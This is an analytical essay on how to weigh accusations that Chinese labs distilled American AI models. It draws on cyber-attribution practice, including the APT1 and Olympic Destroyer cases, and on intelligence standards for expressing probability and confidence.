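# Lessons from cyber attribution for accusations of AI distillation

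## What does it mean to attribute a model's capabilities to distillation?

In machine learning, distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers have used the method for about a decade, often to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own large models. Since 2025, American AI companies have accused Chinese developers of applying it to American models without permission. In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the same charge against six Chinese companies.

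An accusation of distillation often reaches the public as a single statement, such as that a certain Chinese model got its abilities from Claude, the model family of the American company Anthropic. The statement contains several claims that rest on different evidence, only some of which the accuser can access. Separating these claims takes some knowledge of how customers use these models and how developers train them.

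### How a customer queries a model

The strongest American models run on computers that their makers control. Customers use them over the internet, through either a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. An API request names a model, supplies a prompt and includes a key, a secret string that Anthropic requires with every request. Each response includes a unique request identifier and the ID of the organisation that the key belongs to, according to Anthropic's *API overview*. The provider (the company whose model the customer queried) can combine such identifiers with IP addresses and payment details to create account and traffic records, which are logs of who sent which requests, from where, and how they paid.

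Models read and write text in tokens, which are short chunks of characters. An English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Accusers measure alleged campaigns in tokens or in exchanges, where an exchange is one request and its response.

Many recent models write out intermediate working before they answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, and customers pay for it without seeing it. One sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* used 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning, so the customer could read less than a seventh of the output. OpenAI and Anthropic supply a summary at most. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a second model writes the company's summaries, and several recent Claude models may refuse a prompt that tries to get the reasoning into the visible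 answer. A trace contains the steps to an answer as well as the answer, which makes it good training material and gives providers a reason to hide it.

### How a student learns from a teacher

According to Anthropic, a language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text (pretraining), and its developer then refines it with further training (fine-tuning). Distillation can supply the data for fine-tuning. The developer writes prompts, sends them to the teacher model, saves the replies and trains the student model to predict each reply token by token. For a prompt x and a teacher's reply y₁, y₂, …, training adjusts the student to minimize −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher produced.

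The word comes from a 2015 method by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, which went further by training the student to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to all the possible answers. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, pointed out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial APIs do not expose the information this needs. He prefers to call today's practice synthetic data.

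A teacher can also invent practice tasks or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert describes a longer chain. A developer uses outputs from one of OpenAI's GPT models to train a small model that turns PDFs into clean text, runs that small model over many documents, and trains a new model from scratch on the result. Whether the new model counts as distilled from GPT depends on the definition, so anyone who alleges distillation needs to say how long a chain they count.

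Distillation is common among AI companies. Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) by Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Even Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese labs, calls distillation "widely used and legitimate". Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Nvidia built its latest Nemotron models in large part by distilling Chinese ones. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled technology from OpenAI.

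The dispute is over permission. Providers' terms of service generally forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, though providers have seldom enforced the rule. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China. Adversarial distillation is the systematic distillation of a provider's model without the provider's permission. The accusers also call it an attack or theft, while China's commerce ministry regards the word "attack" as a smear on a common industry practice (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

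### Six claims inside one accusation

A full accusation, of the sort that a government might publish, contains six separate claims.

| Claim | What the accuser asserts | Evidence that bears on it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Someone sent the traffic to collect training material | Content, volume and repetition of the prompts | The provider |
| Operator | The named lab ran the accounts | IP addresses, payments, request metadata, timing | The provider, cloud platforms, payment firms, resellers |
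| Use in training | The outputs entered the training of a particular model | Training data and code, or a statistical test on the model | The accused lab; for a test, anyone with enough access to the model |
| Effect on capability | The outputs produced a stated share of the model's ability | A comparison of versions trained with and without them | The accused lab |
| State role | A government knew of the activity or directed it | Intercepted messages, official documents, witnesses | Intelligence agencies and the government in question |
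| Wrongfulness | The activity broke a contract or a law | The terms in force, the facts above, and a reading of the law | The parties, with courts to decide |

Calling traffic extraction means inferring its purpose from its pattern. Anthropic's published example is a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless when one person sends it. Anthropic treats it as extraction when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. That inference is reasonable, but a firm that runs one template over a large archive also sends repetitive traffic in bulk, and an outsider who cannot see the prompts and accounts cannot distinguish that from extraction.

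Naming the operator is harder, because a lab can avoid opening accounts itself by using transfer stations, which are grey-market resellers that pass many customers' requests to a model and hide where each one came from. Anthropic described one such network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed suspected distillation with unrelated requests. The think tank SCSP cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that the presence of a transfer station does not prove that every customer behind it is distilling.

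Running the accounts and training on the outputs are also separate acts. A lab may collect a million replies, find them unhelpful and throw them away. It may also train on replies it never requested, by buying other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as elusive, even if providers can stop the direct ones.

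The provider's logs don't show what happens to a reply after it leaves the provider's servers. Direct proof of that is in the accused lab's training data. The nearest substitute is a provenance test, which uses statistics to assess whether one model derives from another or learned from its outputs. Under the protocol in *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study of such tests, the provider gives its logs of the suspect's queries to an auditor, who compares them with the suspect model's behaviour. The provider must already have found the right logs. According to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), judging from the finished model alone is "quite difficult", but it is easier when the tester also has an earlier version of the same model.

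### How much did the outputs contribute?

Claims about distillation's effect on capability have the least evidence, but much policy argument depends on them. Anthropic contends that people who are unaware of the extraction mistake Chinese labs' progress for proof that export controls on chips have failed. That argument holds only if the extracted outputs contributed substantially to that progress.

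A clean test of distillation's effect would train the same model twice, with and without the teacher's outputs, and compare the scores, but only the accused lab could run it. Outsiders rely on the amount of data instead. Lambert estimated in Interconnects that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to two Chinese labs, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. One of the fine-tuning datasets for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, so that much data could matter. Lambert thinks the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to a third lab, DeepSeek, would have a negligible effect. The amount of data is only a rough guide, since researchers have seen many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse.

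A researcher at the AI company Zyphra was more sceptical, arguing in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts at problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek had already trained one reasoning model that way without starting from distilled data, though less efficiently. Zyphra also distils from other models, so the researcher has first-hand knowledge of the practice and some interest in defending its reputation. Even if the argument is right, a better starting point may still save a lab a lot of time and computing power.

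Anthropic holds that the Chinese labs' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It gives no number, and without one it is hard to say what result would refute the claim. Benchmark scores don't help much, since even SCSP, which favours a firm response to distillation, accepts that they cannot separate a lab's own progress from gains due to distillation. Toner stays closer to what the public evidence supports, saying that distillation gives Chinese developers at least some benefit, that the size of the benefit is unclear, and that distillation is unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason they keep up.

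### The state and the law

Knowing about distillation, encouraging it and directing it are different things, and a provider's logs give little evidence of whether a government did any of them. Press accounts of the September 2026 advisory from three US agencies differ on Beijing's role. Derek Johnson, in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, summarised the agencies' position as tacit encouragement from Beijing without direction. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) summarised it as the Chinese government likely being aware of the campaigns. Neither summary includes an allegation that Beijing ordered them.

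People can agree on the facts of a distillation case and still disagree about whether the conduct was wrongful. Breach of contract is the simplest claim. Toner told the committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all judged that the activity they detected broke their terms of service, and a customer who opens accounts under false names may well break those terms whether or not the outputs later improve a student model. Theft is harder to establish. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions but concedes that whether model outputs qualify as trade secrets is a novel question, and suggests that a charge of unauthorised computer access may fit better.

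### Why four likely claims can make an unlikely accusation

Suppose an analyst studies a fictional lab and assigns each of the first four claims a probability, conditional on the claims above it being true. All the numbers here are invented.

| Claim | Probability, if the claims above it hold | Chance that every claim so far holds |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Operator | 0.90 | 0.86 |
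| Use in training | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Effect on capability | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Every figure in the middle column is above one half, so each step looks likely. But the chance that all four claims hold is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.60, or about 0.36, so the accusation as a whole is more likely false than true. There is a chance of about 0.50 that the lab ran an extraction campaign but the accusation fails at one of the last two steps.

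Even if better logs let the provider prove extraction and identify the operator with certainty, the combined probability would rise only to 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, assuming the other two figures stayed the same. Resolving most of the doubt would require evidence that the accused lab holds.

The four figures can be multiplied only because each is conditional on the earlier claims being true. If the analyst had judged each claim independently of the others, the same figures would fit a joint probability anywhere from 0.15 to 0.60, depending on how the claims are related. The 0.36 also covers only the case where the named lab ran the accounts. The lab could have bought the outputs from someone else, so the probability that the model gained from the teacher by some route is somewhat higher.

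### Three senses of attribution

Technical attribution is a judgement, based on evidence, about who carried out an activity. Public attribution is a decision to announce that judgement, and it is political as well as technical. Legal responsibility is a finding, under a particular body of law, that a person, company or state must answer for the act. A provider can make a technical attribution without announcing it, and a public attribution may never lead to a finding of legal responsibility.

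Investigators of computer intrusions have the most practice at this kind of attribution. They too begin with IP addresses, rented infrastructure and the timing of activity, and their suspects hide behind intermediaries. Much of their evidence belongs to private firms or intelligence agencies that will not publish all of it, and the suspect is often a foreign organisation linked to a government. Security firms have developed routines for this work. Stephen Hilt's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes one used at the security company TrendAI, in which analysts score the evidence, test themselves for bias, and group related activity separately from naming an actor. In a distillation case, identifying the extraction is likewise separate from identifying who carried it out.

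Trade-secret law is the obvious alternative to cyber attribution as a guide to these accusations, because a court can order a party to hand over training records and an intrusion analyst cannot. But criminal indictments against people in China would be difficult to enforce, as the Just Security analysis acknowledges. The comparison with cyber attribution is weakest on capability, because intrusion analysis has no method for measuring how much a model gained from its training data. Still, the accusers have adopted the language and formats of cyber attribution. Anthropic attributed its three campaigns "with high confidence", a phrase familiar from intelligence reports, and the NSA (2026) announced the agencies' accusations against the Chinese companies as a Cybersecurity Advisory.

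## How do investigators trace an intrusion to a state?

An intrusion investigation often starts with a computer behaving oddly and sometimes ends with one government accusing another. Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) distinguishes three things investigators may be trying to identify: the machine the activity came from, the person who operated it, and the adversary ultimately responsible. Identifying one does not necessarily reveal the next.

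### From a machine to a government

Lin describes an invented case in which an intruder takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84, but someone has hijacked it from another computer in Greece. The person at the keyboard in Greece is George, a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The group's head, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior operative in Russia's security service. Two weeks before the intrusion, Ivan told Sergey over dinner that activity at a Defense Department facility in San Francisco was causing him problems, but they did not talk about hacking.

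Records on the San Francisco computer give the investigators the IP address of Karen's machine. A lookup service places the address in Arkansas, a registry shows which internet provider it belongs to, and a subpoena may get them the subscriber's name. But they may be unable to identify the subscriber if the provider has deleted its logs or shares one address among many customers. If Karen lived in Brazil, the investigators might need that country's permission to examine her computer. Once they have access to the computer, they may find malware that contacts an address in Greece, and they then have to repeat the process for the machine at that address.

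In Lin's scenario, evidence from machines cannot show that George was the person typing, since someone else may have stolen his password. Other sources provide further clues. The hackers who have used the malware found on Karen's computer are mostly Chinese. A US intelligence agency has also infiltrated a private Chinese forum where, eight days before the attack, George asked about security at the San Francisco facility. Neither clue is conclusive, and Lin thinks investigators rarely find one that is.

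Lin argues that even with George identified, someone could make a plausible case for blaming Greece, China, the crime group or Russia. When a warship fires on another country's ship, governments presume that the warship's state is responsible unless that state shows that the captain acted alone. Governments have not agreed on an equivalent rule for hackers, so deciding who is responsible is partly a political judgement.

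In a distillation case, the account that sent the queries corresponds to Karen's computer, and investigators may be unable to trace the queries past a transfer station.

### Why certainty falls as the questions get broader

The Q model in Rid and Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014) divides attribution into tactical, operational and strategic questions. Tactical questions concern how the intrusion worked, including how the intruder got in and which code and servers were involved. Operational questions concern what the attack was. To answer them, analysts combine technical and other evidence into competing hypotheses about the attack's design and the attacker's profile. Strategic questions concern who was responsible, why they did it and how the victim should respond.

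Communicating the result is a separate task in the model. An announcement can change the case, because the offenders may stop, switch methods or respond publicly.

Investigators don't have to take the questions in that order. Sometimes an informant or a political crisis alerts officials before anyone notices a technical trace. Whatever the order, answers to strategic questions are usually less certain than answers to tactical ones. Forensic evidence can often establish how an intruder entered a network, but investigators have to infer the motive, and more detail about the code may not help.

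A wider range of sources helps investigators trace an intrusion, and Rid and Buchanan call that range the aperture of an investigation. They give the example of Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions discovered in 1998 at the Defense Department, NASA and other American institutions. The case initially overwhelmed the FBI. A military task force then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which could show whether someone had recently installed communications equipment. With that evidence, the investigators attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

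Few private firms have such sources, which is largely why Rid and Buchanan consider states with strong intelligence agencies better placed than companies to attribute attacks. AI providers share most of that disadvantage, but they have records of their customers' payments, whereas the typical security firm cannot trace how an intruder paid for servers.

### Which traces can an intruder fake?

An indicator is an observable trace, such as an IP address or a payment record, that helps link activity to an actor. In 2018, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set out five kinds of indicator in *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*. According to ODNI's *Cyber Threat Framework*, two ODNI cyber offices wrote the guide as a collection of best practices for cases when information is incomplete or contradictory.

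| Indicator | What it covers | How an intruder could fake or hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Tradecraft | Habits, such as the order in which an operator runs commands | Imitate a routine that someone has published, though this is hard to keep up for months |
| Infrastructure | Servers, domain names and IP addresses | Rent servers under a false name, or hijack someone else's |
| Malware | The intruder's software, and traces of how its author built it | Buy, steal or copy another group's code, or edit the traces |
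| Intent | The intruder's purpose, judged from the targets and the political context | Attack decoy targets, or rely on other suspects having the same motive |
| Outside sources | Findings from companies, journalists and researchers | Spread a false claim of responsibility that others repeat |

ODNI considered tradecraft the most important of the five because habits are harder to change than tools. Large hacking groups also need strict procedures so that operators can fill in for one another, according to *‘Unpacking’ technical attribution and challenges for ensuring stability in cyberspace*, an article by policy scholars and industry experts on Securelist, a site run by the security company Kaspersky. An operator who collects the same information in the same order on every new machine may therefore be recognisable across several victims. ODNI warned, however, that a habit becomes less useful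 as evidence once it is public and others can copy it.

Malware can be strong evidence when few people have it. Researchers were reasonably certain that whoever wrote Stuxnet, which sabotaged industrial equipment, also wrote Duqu, a spying program, because the two shared important modules that were not widely available. Such cases are becoming rarer. Many attackers now use free public tools, and Kaspersky has seen separate groups with the same sponsor share software and procedures.

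Some intruders plant a false flag, a trace meant to make investigators blame someone else. Securelist's contributors suspect that this happens more often than the industry realises.

### How a cluster becomes a named group

Analysts at security firms rarely try to identify an individual like George. They group incidents that share tools, servers and habits, and give each cluster a label. When analysts conclude that "APT41" carried out an attack, they mean that it belongs with the earlier incidents under that label. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled and patient intruder.) This does not establish who the people behind APT41 are. DomainTools' *Conceptualizing a Continuum of Cyber Threat Attribution* places this behavioural attribution at one end of a range of judgements, and an analyst has to decide how far along it to go.

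No security firm sees every incident, so firms find different parts of the same activity and choose their own labels. The group that the American security firm Mandiant described in *APT1* (2013) is also known as Comment Crew, Comment Panda, TG-8223, Group 3, GIF89a and Byzantine Candor, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *PLA Unit 61398*.

Analysts who merge clusters too early may mislead everyone who later relies on the link. Several intruders may be inside a prominent victim's network at once, so an analyst may assign one group's tool to another. Firms therefore use provisional labels. In December 2020 Mandiant, then part of the security company FireEye, gave the label UNC2452 (UNC for "uncategorized") to the intruders who had tampered with software updates from SolarWinds. It did not merge that cluster with APT29, a group long associated with Russian foreign intelligence,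 until April 2022. The US government had blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the intrusion a year earlier.

TrendAI's provisional labels begin with SHADOW. SHADOW-EARTH-007, for example, would be a cluster whose apparent motive is espionage, and it might become Earth Demon if a review board approved a permanent name. Hilt describes how the evidence for such a decision is scored. Each type of evidence gets a letter from A to F for the reliability of its source and a number from 1 to 6 for how credibly it ties to the actor. A single IP address always scores D4, meaning "not usually reliable" and "doubtful", because unrelated people reuse and rent addresses. A custom malware loader, a program that installs other malware, scores A2 because someone had to build it and groups tend to keep such tools. An online nickname that recurs across forums and a consistent choice of victims both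 score B2.

TrendAI's analysts do not adjust these scores to fit a case. They look for strong evidence about the adversary, its capabilities, its infrastructure and its victims. They must also build the best alternative explanation they can, and may raise their confidence only after the evidence rules that explanation out. Hilt gives no formula for combining the scores, so outsiders can follow the reasoning but cannot recompute a result.

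Fixed scores stop an analyst from inflating the evidence for a favourite suspect, but a skilful forgery of a custom loader would start at A2, just as a genuine one would. The scheme's only protection against such forgeries is the search for alternative explanations.

### APT1 and Unit 61398

Mandiant announced on 19 February 2013 that it had linked APT1 to a unit of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The evidence came from seven years of investigating intrusions against nearly 150 victims and is relevant to all three of Lin's targets.

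Mandiant had records of APT1's operators logging in to their attack servers 1,905 times over two years through Remote Desktop, a Microsoft tool for controlling a computer from a distance. The logins came from 832 IP addresses, 817 of which traced back to China. The operator's keyboard was set to simplified Chinese in 1,849 of the sessions. The operators also used a relay program called HTRAN from 614 addresses, 613 of which belonged to four address blocks in Shanghai.

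Mandiant could identify some of the operators only as online personas. UglyGorilla had registered APT1's domains, written some of its malware and, in 2004, expressed interest in China's "cyber troops". Another persona had used a Shanghai phone number to open email accounts, and a third gave his location as Pudong, a district of Shanghai. Lin notes that Mandiant was confident about the personas but much less sure of anyone's real name.

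The case that Unit 61398 was responsible for APT1's intrusions depended on similarities between the two. The unit was headquartered in Pudong, a district served by two of the four Shanghai networks. It required its staff to know English and computer network operations, and 87% of APT1's victims were headquartered in countries where English is the native language. Mandiant estimated that APT1 needed dozens or perhaps hundreds of operators, and that the unit had at least hundreds of staff. It also found that state-owned China Telecom had supplied the unit with special fibre-optic lines in the name of national defence.

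All of this evidence came from unclassified sources, and none of it was an order to attack anyone. Mandiant acknowledged one "unlikely" alternative, that a secret organisation of Chinese speakers with similar resources was running the same kind of campaign just outside the unit's gates. A contractor or another Chinese agency in the same city would have been a more plausible alternative, and the login records would fit either of them about as well as they fit Unit 61398. Those records are strong evidence that the intruders worked from Shanghai, but the case for Unit 61398 depends on weaker evidence about its location, mission and size.

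Mandiant's last step was to link the unit to China's leadership. The PLA reports to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, so Mandiant reasoned that senior party members must have directed any large campaign by the army. An accuser cannot use the same reasoning to link a private AI lab to Beijing, because a company may act for its own commercial reasons.

Publication had a cost. Mcwhorter (2013), in *Mandiant Exposes APT1*, wrote that the firm risked losing much of its ability to collect intelligence on the group, but judged that without a solid link to China, observers could go on dismissing such intrusions as uncoordinated or merely criminal. The firm released more than 3,000 indicators, which allowed other defenders to search their own networks for the same traces. China called the report "groundless", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive cyberattacks from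 China?*

In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five PLA officers with hacking American companies and a trade union. They placed the officers in Unit 61398 and identified one, Wang Dong, as UglyGorilla. According to Rid and Buchanan, the indictment also included evidence that the operators had set their infrastructure to check for instructions only during certain hours, and switched it off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. This pattern matched business hours in Shanghai, but also everywhere else in that time zone, so it was useful because it agreed with the login records.

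The charges made Mandiant's account more credible. But an indictment is only an accusation, and this one was not fully independent of Mandiant's account, since the prosecutors could read Mandiant's findings before they filed.

### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disabled much of the organisers' network. Wi-Fi failed, and the official website went down, so some spectators could not print their tickets. The malware, which Cisco's security group Talos named Olympic Destroyer, spread using stolen passwords and left the computers it reached unable to start.

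Over the following days, researchers found code resemblances that pointed to several countries, including North Korea, China and Russia. The most striking resemblance was to malware from Lazarus, the group that the US government had linked to North Korea and blamed for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. When Microsoft's development tools build a Windows program, they add a small block of data, called the Rich header, that records which versions of the tools the author used. Kaspersky's researchers found that the part of Olympic Destroyer that wiped data had a Rich header identical to one in earlier Lazarus malware.

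The investigators at first took the match as very strong evidence that Lazarus was responsible. But the motive was puzzling, and what they saw at an affected site in South Korea did not fit the group's usual methods, so they compared the header with the program it was attached to. The header indicated that the author had used Visual C++ 6, which dates from 1998, but the program contained code from Visual Studio 2010, including a reference to a Windows component that did not exist in 1998. The mismatch showed that someone had copied the header from a Lazarus file.

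Proving the forgery removed a reason to blame North Korea, but it did not identify the forger. Michael Matonis, an analyst at FireEye, separately traced malicious Word documents to the servers behind them. One domain in that network had also been used in 2016 intrusions against US state election boards, which American prosecutors attributed to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. US officials had told reporters within weeks of the ceremony that the GRU was responsible. In October 2020 prosecutors charged six officers of GRU Unit 74455 over this and other attacks. Russia also had a motive, because the Olympic authorities had barred its athletes from competing under their own flag over state-run doping.

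The false flag did not fool US intelligence for long, but that may not have been its main purpose. The Cipher Brief argues that such operations often aim to weaken public confidence in attribution, because a government will find it harder to respond if its citizens doubt that it has the right culprit.

### Rival explanations, independent evidence and revision

TrendAI tests its conclusions with analysis of competing hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists the plausible explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. The most useful evidence is whatever would be surprising if one of the explanations were true.

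In the Olympic case, an analyst would expect the matching header whether Lazarus wrote the malware or someone else wanted to frame Lazarus, so it does little to separate the two explanations. The conflict between the header and the code is evidence of a frame-up, because a Lazarus programmer who built the file normally would not have produced it. North Korean hackers could in theory have forged their own header badly to look like victims of a frame-up. Analysts could not rule that out from the header, which is why the evidence from the servers was so important.

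Writing down rival explanations also helps investigators control their prejudices. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who discover that Saudi Shia activists carried out the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. The investigators might assume that Iran had directed the activists, even if the evidence did not support that conclusion. An American AI company that already expects Chinese competitors to copy its models could make a similar mistake when it sees suspicious traffic from China.

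Several clues are much stronger evidence than one only if they could have turned out differently from one another. In an invented example, an investigator begins with even odds that an intruder works in Shanghai. A Shanghai IP address is ten times as likely if the intruder works there as if they don't, and so is a Chinese keyboard setting. If the clues are independent, the odds rise to 10 × 10, or 100 to 1. But an outsider working through a hijacked office computer in Shanghai might produce both clues. If the second clue always accompanies the first, it adds nothing, and the odds stay at 10 to 1. Rid and Buchanan warn that such formality can suggest more precision than an investigation has, and few analysts could defend the number ten. The arithmetic is still a good reason to ask whether two clues have a common cause.

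The same problem affects agreement between organisations. Three firms that reach the same conclusion by investigating separate victims support it much better than three firms that all rely on one shared list of IP addresses.

Investigators also have to change their minds when the evidence changes. In 2010 Mandiant said that the Chinese government might have authorised the intrusions, but that nobody could determine the extent of its involvement. Three years later it said it had the evidence to go further. Kaspersky's researchers, by contrast, gave up a match that had looked excellent. A provisional label makes such changes easy, because a firm can split or merge clusters without having accused anyone. Once an accuser has publicly named a company or a government, a correction may come too late to undo the resulting sanctions or lost business.

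## What do "high confidence" and "likely" mean in an attribution?

US intelligence analysts describe their uncertainty on two scales. They use a fixed set of words such as "likely", called estimative language, to express how probable it is that a judgement is true. They use a confidence level of low, moderate or high to rate the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it. A reader who confuses the two can badly misread what an accuser is claiming.

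### Directive 203 and the British yardstick

The American rules are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Congress called for stricter standards in 2004, after the 9/11 attacks and a flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The estimate had used confidence levels without explaining them. ODNI has since made small amendments to the directive, on matters such as annual training, and its *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists it.

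Analysts who express a probability must choose from seven bands, each with two permitted wordings. British analysts have a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the current version.

| US terms | US range | Nearest British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
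| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely; probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

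"Likely" means almost the same on the American and British scales, but the scales differ below the midpoint. An American analyst would call an event with a 42% chance "unlikely", while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds more worrying. Adjacent American bands share an endpoint, so an 80% chance could be either "likely" or "very likely". The British bands have gaps between them, so no British term covers a chance of exactly 50%.

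A "likely" judgement leaves a lot of room for error. If the agencies behind the September 2026 advisory used the word in the directive's sense when they said Beijing was likely aware of distillation, they allowed a 20 to 45% chance that it was unaware.

British analysts use words rather than percentages because most of their judgements are not based on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. They may use other wording, but under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* they should explain what it means.

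### Likely, but with low confidence

Under Directive 203, confidence may depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analysts understand the topic. The directive does not define "high", "moderate" or "low". In a 2019 paper that ODNI released in 2024, researchers at the National Intelligence University found that most agencies used these three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the most weight on the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving them. The researchers also noticed an apparent habit of choosing "moderate" for most products.

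Britain has a common procedure for choosing among the same three levels. Analysts use an evaluation tool that covers the information, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. They then write a short statement of where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it.

American analysts must not put a confidence level and a probability word in the same sentence. The rule dates from 2013, when ODNI introduced it for its most important products after senior officials complained that the combination was confusing. If an analyst writes, "We have moderate confidence that the lab likely ran the accounts", one reader may think "moderate" weakens "likely", and another may think it repeats it.

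An analyst who followed the rule might write this about a fictional lab:

> The lab likely ran the accounts. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on one reseller's payment records, which we could not check against another source.

The first sentence means that the claim has a 55 to 80% chance of being true. The second means that checking the records could change that estimate greatly.

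An analyst can also have high confidence in a middling probability. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can have high confidence that the next toss has an even chance of landing heads. But confidence and probability are not fully independent, because weak evidence cannot justify near-certainty. The National Intelligence University researchers considered "probably" with moderate confidence plausible, but called "almost certainly" with low confidence nonsensical.

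### Two indicators, or one counted twice

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference between a probability and the strength of its support. Suppose that 10% of suspects like a certain lab are guilty. Investigators find two indicators that point to the lab. Each appears for 80% of guilty suspects and 8% of innocent ones, so it is ten times as likely to appear if the suspect is guilty.

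Among 1,000 such suspects, 100 are guilty and 900 are innocent. The first indicator appears for 80 of the guilty and 72 of the innocent, so a suspect with that indicator has an 80 in 152 chance of being guilty, or about 53%. The figure is low for such a strong clue because innocent suspects outnumber guilty ones nine to one.

If the second indicator is independent of the first, it appears for 64 of the remaining 80 guilty suspects but only about 6 of the remaining 72 innocent ones, so the probability of guilt rises to about 92% for a suspect with both. If instead the first indicator is a match in the provider's list of IP addresses, and the second is a security firm's report that relies on the same list, all 152 remaining suspects will also appear in the report, guilty and innocent alike. The probability then stays at 53%.

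In odds, as in the earlier Shanghai example, each indicator that adds new information multiplies the starting 1 to 9 by ten.

| Evidence | Odds of guilt | Probability | US term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 9 | 10% | Very unlikely |
| One indicator | 10 to 9 | 53% | Roughly even chance |
| Two independent indicators | 100 to 9 | 92% | Very likely |
| Two indicators, the second repeating the first | 10 to 9 | 53% | Roughly even chance |

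Often the investigator will not know whether the indicators are independent. Suppose the two possibilities are equally probable, whether or not the suspect is guilty. Both indicators would then appear for 72 of the 100 guilty suspects and about 39 of the 900 innocent ones, so the probability of guilt would be about 65%. That is "likely" on the American scale, but an analyst would have good reason to attach low confidence to it, because one phone call asking the security firm where it got its data would move the estimate to 92% if the indicators are independent or 53% if they are not.

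The starting probability matters just as much. If only 1% of such suspects were guilty, two independent indicators would raise the probability of guilt to only about 50%. An accuser who lists indicators without saying how plausible the accusation was beforehand has left out part of the calculation.

In *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (2026), Jackisch, a researcher at the methodology lab of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, proposes using confidence to adjust the probability itself. Analysts would start from how often similar cases turn out a certain way, and their confidence in the evidence would determine how far they may depart from that figure. Officials would get one number, which is simpler to use. But that number would not show whether a 65% estimate would survive further checks or whether a phone call could overturn it, so there is still a case for reporting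 confidence separately.

### Why the NSA chose "moderate" in 2017

In January 2017 the CIA, the FBI and the NSA published an assessment of Russian interference in the previous year's US presidential election. The three agencies had the same level of confidence in most of its main judgements, but not in the judgement that Vladimir Putin and the Russian government "aspired" to help Donald Trump's chances when possible by discrediting Hillary Clinton. All three agreed with that judgement, but the CIA and the FBI had high confidence in it and the NSA had moderate confidence, according to ODNI's *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017), which includes the declassified assessment. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Findings on the 2017 Intelligence Community Assessment* (2018) confirmed that this was the only such difference.

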